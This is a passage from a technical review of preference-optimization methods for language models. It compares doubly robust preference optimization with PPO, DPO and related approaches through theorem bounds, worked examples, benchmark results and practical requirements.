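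The preference model also reduces the bias from clipping, even when the data policy is known. In the original example, capping the weights at 2 lowers the importance-sampling estimate from 0.65 to 0.47, which wrongly suggests that people prefer the reference policy. The doubly robust estimate falls only to 0.61 with the wrong preference model and stays at 0.65 with the true one. Some form of clipping is hard to avoid with long responses, so this protection may matter more in practice than consistency under a wrong data policy.

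## Comparison with reward-model pipelines and direct preference optimization

The PPO pipeline and DPO use neither importance weights nor an estimate of the data policy. DRPO uses both, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of its correction outweighs the noise in the weights and the extra computation. Xu and colleagues argue that it does, based on experiments on summarization and dialogue and a theorem bounding how much reward each method can lose.

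### The three bounds in Theorem 7

Theorem 7 assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that rewards are bounded and that the policy class contains the best policy. The table gives an upper bound, up to constant factors, on the expected reward each method loses relative to that policy. As before, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $v$ is the complexity of the policy class and $e_\pi$ is the relative error in the estimated data policy. The reward model's root mean squared error is $e_r$, and $\bar c$ is the smallest reward gap, over all prompts, between the best and second-best responses.

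| Method | Upper bound on lost reward |
|---|---|
| PPO pipeline | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + v/n + e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-\bar c/\beta} + \tfrac1\beta\sqrt{v/n} + e_\pi$ |
| DRPO | $\beta + \sqrt{v/n} + v/n + e_r\,e_\pi$ |

The argument for DRPO rests on the last term in each row. If both errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, each is 0.1 with 10,000 comparisons. The last term is then 0.1 for the PPO pipeline and DPO but 0.01 for DRPO, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error.

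The PPO pipeline can lose reward by underestimating the reward of the best policy or overestimating that of the policy it chooses, and both errors are at most proportional to $e_r$. In DPO, the policy's log-ratio to the reference policy encodes the reward, so changing the reference policy in that ratio shifts the encoded reward by an amount proportional to $\beta$. Converting the reward back into a policy divides by $\beta$, which cancels this factor, so the effect on the policy doesn't shrink as the penalty gets lighter.

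DRPO's row follows from the earlier regret bound for total preference. When rewards are bounded, the slope of the logistic function stays above a positive minimum, so a policy that loses little total preference also loses little reward. But the conversion factor can be large. The lost reward is at most about 5 times the lost total preference if rewards span a range of 1, and at most about 150 times if they span a range of 5. The PPO pipeline's bound has no such factor because the pipeline estimates reward directly.

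DPO's bound also depends on choosing $\beta$ well. Xu and colleagues set it to $C\log n/\bar c$ for some constant $C$, but this fraction appears to be inverted. With 10,000 comparisons, $C = 0.5$ and $\bar c = 1$, their formula gives $\beta = 4.6$ and a first term of 0.80. The inverse, $\bar c/(C\log n)$, gives $\beta = 0.22$ and a first term of 0.01, which matches the behavior they describe. This apparent error doesn't affect the theorem.

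### What the bounds hide

A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller loss, since the larger bound may overstate the loss. Xu and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they note that the sampling terms for PPO and DPO match lower bounds that Nika and colleagues proved in 2024. They also report that PPO's actual loss grows in proportion to the reward error when rewards are linear and prompts follow a normal distribution.

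DRPO's upper bound does not apply in that setting, because Theorem 7 assumes bounded rewards and a linear reward over normally distributed prompts is unbounded. If it did apply, it would establish a real advantage for DRPO there, even if the bound is not tight. In other settings, reward error does not hurt PPO. In the running example, the wrong reward model puts the gap between A and B at 0.41 instead of 1.39 but still ranks B first, so with a light enough penalty PPO finds the same policy as it would with the true rewards.

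The constants matter more. Theorem 7 assumes that no importance weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ and treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed. The proofs keep track of it, and the error terms are then

$$\text{PPO: } \frac{e_r}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DRPO: } \frac{e_r\,e_\pi}{\varepsilon}.$$

DRPO's term is smaller only if $e_\pi$ is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The estimated data policy must therefore be accurate to within 10% if weights can reach 100, and to within 1% if they can reach 10,000. For a 200-token response, a 1% error is about 0.07% per token if the token errors are independent.

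The sampling terms differ in the same way, since DRPO's $\sqrt{v/n}$ has a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ that PPO's lacks. PPO's term comes only from the finite number of prompts, because the labels affect the policy only through the reward model. A developer can therefore shrink it by adding unlabeled prompts. Shrinking DRPO's term requires more labeled comparisons, because each label enters DRPO's correction with a weight.

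DPO's row isn't quite comparable with the other two. Its proof requires every response to have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, a much stronger condition than bounded weights, and uses a measure of error in the data policy that is never smaller than the one used elsewhere in the table. It also requires the gap $\bar c$ to be positive for every prompt. For text, the second-best response may differ from the best only by a comma, which makes $\bar c$ tiny and the bound very loose even though the second-best response is almost as good.

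Theorem 7 still helps identify which errors can affect each method. Its bounds give DRPO a clear advantage when the developer knows the data policy and the weights are moderate. PPO could have the better bound when responses are long and the data policy is estimated.

### DPO with a different reference policy

Xu and colleagues treat any difference between DPO's reference policy and the policy that generated the data as an error, and they state that a constant difference causes a loss that never goes to zero. This is hard to accept for a flexible policy class once the two policies are distinguished. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data cover every response, DPO with any reference policy converges to that policy reweighted by the usual factor $\exp(r^*(x,y)/\beta)$, so the reward it encodes is exactly right. The reference policy sets where the penalty is measured from, so changing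 it means training reaches the optimum of a different penalized objective.

Suppose response A has reward 0, response B has reward 1, and the data policy produces each half the time, but the reference policy produces B only 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, a policy trained with DPO then produces B 94.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% if the reference policy had matched the data policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are 99.96% and essentially 100%. The gap shrinks as the penalty weakens, even though the reference policy differs from the data policy by the same amount.

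The term $e_\pi$ in DPO's bound partly measures how limited the policy class is. The proof derives this term from the policy that encodes the true reward relative to the data policy. That policy encodes a different reward when measured against another reference. A flexible class also contains a policy that encodes the true reward relative to the new reference, so DPO can find that policy instead. A real network may not be able to express this second policy, in which case the loss can persist.

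DRPO is more sensitive in this respect because its weights have the data policy's probabilities as denominators. If those probabilities are wrong, the weights are wrong, whatever the developer wants to penalize.

### When a reward model beats DPO

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the choice between a reward model and DPO depends on which of them has the right form. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three responses, the reward model does better. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where the average reward is 2.

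If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO with $\beta = 1$ moves to about $\theta = 1$, and the average reward falls to 1.85. The PPO pipeline with an accurate reward model scores the responses the policy produces. It moves the other way, to about $\theta = -1$, and the average reward rises to 2.42.

The result reverses in the earlier example with short, medium and long answers. A reward model that could score answers only by length ranked the long answer first, although people prefer the medium one. With a light penalty, PPO would converge on the long answer. DPO would favor the medium answer if its policy could set the probability of each answer separately.

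DRPO does well in both examples if the data policy is known and produces every response often enough. In the first, it avoids DPO's mistake because, like PPO, it evaluates the policy's own responses. In the second, its correction removes the bias of the length-based model. Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from similar networks, so neither is likely to have exactly the right form.

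### Results on summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Anthropic's HH dialogues. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of responses in random order. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained DRPO's preference models from the same base model and on the same data as PPO's reward model.

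On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO and stayed ahead at lower sampling temperatures. On HH, the version with a general preference model, DRPO-GPM, did best. The Bradley-Terry version, DRPO-BT, roughly tied with DPO and beat PPO in 57% of comparisons. The order was the same at all three temperatures.

In a conference talk, Xu and colleagues also compared DRPO with IPO, three DPO variants (Dr. DPO, cDPO and rDPO), ORPO, CPO and RSO. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning and uses no reference policy. CPO, here short for contrastive preference optimization, also uses no reference policy and is unrelated to the causal method with the same abbreviation. RSO uses rejection sampling to make the training pairs resemble responses from the optimal policy.

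The second column of the table shows the percentage of comparisons DRPO won against each method on TL;DR. The other two show the percentage in which the models trained on HH beat their starting point on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, unadjusted |
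|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5 | 92.16 | 90.93 |
| rDPO | 65.0 | 86.89 | 85.71 |
| DRPO | – | 86.38 | 84.84 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 85.05 | 84.28 |
| DPO | – | 83.90 | 84.09 |
| RSO | 69.5 | 80.62 | 79.50 |
| IPO | 98.5 | 78.29 | 78.88 |
| ORPO | 57.5 | 75.92 | 53.91 |
| CPO | 90.0 | 73.59 | 71.28 |

Every TL;DR figure is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 comparisons per method. With that many comparisons, the margin of error for the result against ORPO would be about 7 points, so that lead would be barely distinguishable from a tie. The 98.5% result against IPO is suspiciously high because IPO and DRPO maximize the same objective when data are unlimited. It probably reflects how IPO's training went more than IPO's objective.

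Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO did poorly on TL;DR because its reference policy came from a different dataset than the summaries people compared. ORPO and CPO, which don't use a reference policy, give this explanation mixed support. ORPO came closest to DRPO, as expected if the reference policy were the problem, but CPO lost 90% of the time. DPO also improved at lower temperatures, which suggests that some of its losses came from sampling unlikely words.

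The paper attributes PPO's weak results on HH to a misspecified reward model, and its training notes support this. PPO could collapse into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model became overconfident, so the researchers stopped fitting the reward model after one pass through the data, when it correctly predicted 72.1% of held-out preferences. DRPO-BT did better with the same reward model. But it also differs from PPO in its objective, its penalty and its lack of a value network, so DRPO's correction may not account for the whole gain. Training DRPO without the correction would separate its effect from those of the other differences.

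### AlpacaEval and noisy labels

AlpacaEval tests whether the gains on HH carry over to other kinds of instructions. The benchmark normally compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, but the small models nearly always lost that comparison. Xu and colleagues instead compared their answers with those of the model before preference training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

Dr. DPO won this comparison, leading DRPO by almost 6 points after the adjustment for length. DRPO's unadjusted lead over plain DPO was 0.75 points, or about six of the 805 instructions, which is smaller than the margin of error of about 2.5 points on each win rate near 85%. The VRPO paper reports the same unadjusted score for Dr. DPO, and 93.79% for VRPO. If the two tests used the same setup, VRPO did considerably better than DRPO on this benchmark.

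One possible reason is that HH contains many doubtful labels. Dr. DPO and rDPO, the two methods that beat DRPO, were designed to handle mistaken labels, which double robustness doesn't address. In their talk, Xu and colleagues describe DRPO as "orthogonal" to such methods, meaning a developer could combine them.

If a known 10% of labels were flipped at random, for instance, the developer could replace a label of 1 in DRPO's residual with 1.125 and a label of 0 with −0.125. The adjusted label equals the true preference probability on average, so the correction would again target the right total preference. However, the adjustment would increase label noise by at least 56%. To stay protected against a wrong data policy, the developer would also need a preference model that was fitted with the same adjustment or is known to be accurate.

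### How far the evidence goes

The judging instructions limit what these experiments can show. For summaries, Xu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to prefer the shorter of two clear summaries that preserve the main idea. This counteracts the usual preference for length, but win rates then partly measure agreement with that rule. For dialogue, they had the judge compare responses only on helpfulness, although the HH dataset also covers harmlessness.

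One of the published examples shows how a judge can miss a factual mistake. A Reddit user wrote that a friend had secretly emailed herself private photos from the user's phone. DRPO-BT's summary got the sender wrong. The judge still praised it for capturing the main issue and preferred it to DPO's summary, which was hard to follow.

Tuning may have affected the results too. Xu and colleagues tried several penalty weights for PPO, plus several learning rates on HH, and reported its best version. They didn't tune DRPO extensively, so its wins over PPO are the most convincing part of the comparison. They ran DPO and its variants with default settings, and tuning $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap between DPO and DRPO.

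DRPO appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and its code is public. Because of hardware limits, its training experiments stop at models with 1.5 billion parameters. Later tests of DIPO, the closest related method, stop at the same size. VRPO's results are not fully independent evidence, since its lead authors also worked on DRPO.

Results at this scale may not carry over to much larger models. Larger preference models should make smaller errors, so the correction would have less error to remove. Importance weights may not become easier to handle, because they depend on how far training moves the policy and how long the responses are. However, a large developer that collects comparisons of its own models' responses can record the exact probabilities of those responses, which outside researchers using public datasets usually can't do.

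### Learning the link between reward and preference

Other methods address the same errors without a doubly robust correction. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) treats the link function, which turns a reward gap into a preference probability, as unknown. It requires only that a larger reward gap never lowers the probability, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes the link function is logistic.

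This is possible because of the relation behind DPO. The policy that maximizes reward under a KL constraint has a log-ratio to the reference policy that equals the reward divided by $\beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. Write $t$ for the difference between the log-ratios of two responses. The preference probability must then be some increasing function of $t$, whatever the link. DPO fixes that function in advance, and Kallus proposes three ways to avoid doing so:

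- **Profiling** alternates between two steps. It finds the increasing curve that best fits the labels for the current policy, then improves the policy with that curve.
- **Orthogonalizing** estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar values of $t$. Errors in the curve then affect the policy mainly through products of small errors, much as in doubly robust estimation.
- **Ranking** doesn't estimate a curve. It looks for a policy under which $t$ tends to be higher for comparisons that the first response won than for those it lost.

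When the link function is unknown, the scale of the rewards cannot be determined, because rescaling the rewards and the link function together leaves every probability unchanged. Developers therefore set a limit on the KL divergence, which determines how strongly the rewards influence the policy.

Kallus tested the methods in 1,000 simulations, each with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons. The true link between reward gap and preference probability was the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, a reward gap of 1 gives a preference probability of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. Doubling the gap therefore multiplies the log-odds by more than 11, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model it would only double them.

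All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link shifted further from logistic, DPO got worse, and so did the ranking method, which used a logistic approximation in practice. Profiling was steady but less accurate, and orthogonalizing was best throughout. The simulation gave every method the right kind of reward and varied only the link, so it tested only the kind of error these methods are meant to handle.

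The methods still assume that each response has a single reward. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, leaving the link unknown allows the preference for A over C to be anything from 70% up, instead of exactly 84%. If the true figure is 60%, no link can fit it, but a general preference model of the kind DRPO can use might.

### Reward models that follow the policy

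Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model as the policy changes, which addresses a different problem. Like DRPO, their method requires the data policy's probabilities, but extreme importance weights do less harm because they affect only how the reward model is fitted.

Refitting the length-based reward model can make it rank the policy's current answers correctly while misranking others. It scores the short, medium and long answers 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1. If the policy comes to give only medium and long answers, the reweighted fit has $\theta = -1$ and correctly ranks the medium answer above the long one. But it now ranks the short answer, the worst of the three, above both.

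Refitting makes a misspecified model accurate near the current policy but less accurate on other responses, so the policy has to move in small steps between refits. This may be partly why moving the penalty's reference policy forward after each round helped in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. DRPO corrects the policy's estimated value without requiring the preference model to become accurate.

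### Training against the worst-case regret

A developer who doubts the reward model can also choose a policy that would do reasonably well under any plausible correction to it. The standard approach, distributionally robust optimization, maximizes the lowest reward the policy could receive under these corrections. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is too cautious, and instead minimize the largest possible regret, which is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same correction.

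Suppose a reward model scores three responses 2, 1.5 and 0, and its errors on them add up to at most 1. A policy that always gives the first response has a worst-case regret of 0.5, which occurs if the second response's true reward is 2.5. Giving the first response 75% of the time and the second 25% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.375, the minimum. The standard approach would give each of these two responses half the time, even though the first has a higher score. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes worst-case regret always spreads some probability over the responses with the next-highest scores and gives the rest to the top one.

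The method is a small change to GRPO, which compares several responses to each prompt. It gives sampled responses a bonus that increases with uncertainty about the rewards. The assumed uncertainty grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, since reward models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar text. The method doesn't use a separate KL penalty.

The paper's main test used a held-out reward model in place of human judgment. Peak scores were 1.43 for the new method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the standard robust approach. Reaching these peaks in practice requires knowing when to stop training.

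Unlike DRPO, this method doesn't use the recorded labels again after fitting the reward model. It can therefore hedge against errors of a given size, but it can't detect specific ones, such as the reward model overrating long answers. But it needs no estimate of the data policy and stays usable when importance weights would be enormous.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

Collecting human comparisons of the current policy's responses helps all three methods. The reward model is trained on the kinds of responses it will score, DPO trains on pairs that its own policy might produce, and DRPO's weights return to 1 at the start of each round.

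Collecting comparisons in stages can greatly increase the amount of usable data. Suppose training moves the policy to a KL divergence of 4 from its starting point. Under the earlier normal approximation for token ratios, 10,000 comparisons collected at the start would have an effective sample size of about 3 by the end. If the developer instead collects 2,500 comparisons before each of four equal steps in the same direction, the divergence within each step is 0.25, and the effective sample size at the end of each step is about 1,500.

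Each round has fewer labels than a single large dataset, so early decisions are noisier. Training also has to wait for annotators, and a team working with a public dataset may have no budget for them. Wang and colleagues consider the need for additional data and training stages a drawback of these approaches.

### Data, computation and tuning

The table compares the practical requirements of the methods. All of them start from a set of recorded comparisons.

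| Method | Further data needed | Main work during training | Settings that need care |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO pipeline | none | sampling and scoring responses, training a value network | penalty weight, learning rate, when to stop fitting the reward model |
| DPO | none | computing probabilities of recorded responses | penalty weight, reference policy |
| DRPO | data policy's probabilities, or an estimate | sampling responses and scoring them against recorded ones | penalty weight, clipping limits, number of samples |
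| Orthogonalized link | none | DPO's work plus repeated estimates of the curve | KL limit, amount of smoothing |
| Reweighted reward model | data policy's probabilities, or an estimate | several rounds of reward fitting and policy training | strength of the weights, number of rounds |
| Worst-case regret | none | GRPO's work plus a bonus for each response | assumed size of reward errors, temperature of the bonus |
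| New comparisons | new human labels | alternating between labeling and training | number of rounds, labels per round |

DPO takes far less computation than the other methods, which makes it easier to tune. A team could try many values of $\beta$ with the computation needed for one DRPO run, so a fair comparison would give each method the same total computing budget, including failed runs. DRPO's extra computation is easiest to justify when human labels are expensive compared with computing time and the data policy's probabilities are on record. If those probabilities are missing, part of the budget has to go toward estimating them, and an inaccurate estimate can make DRPO perform worse than the preference model it was meant to correct.
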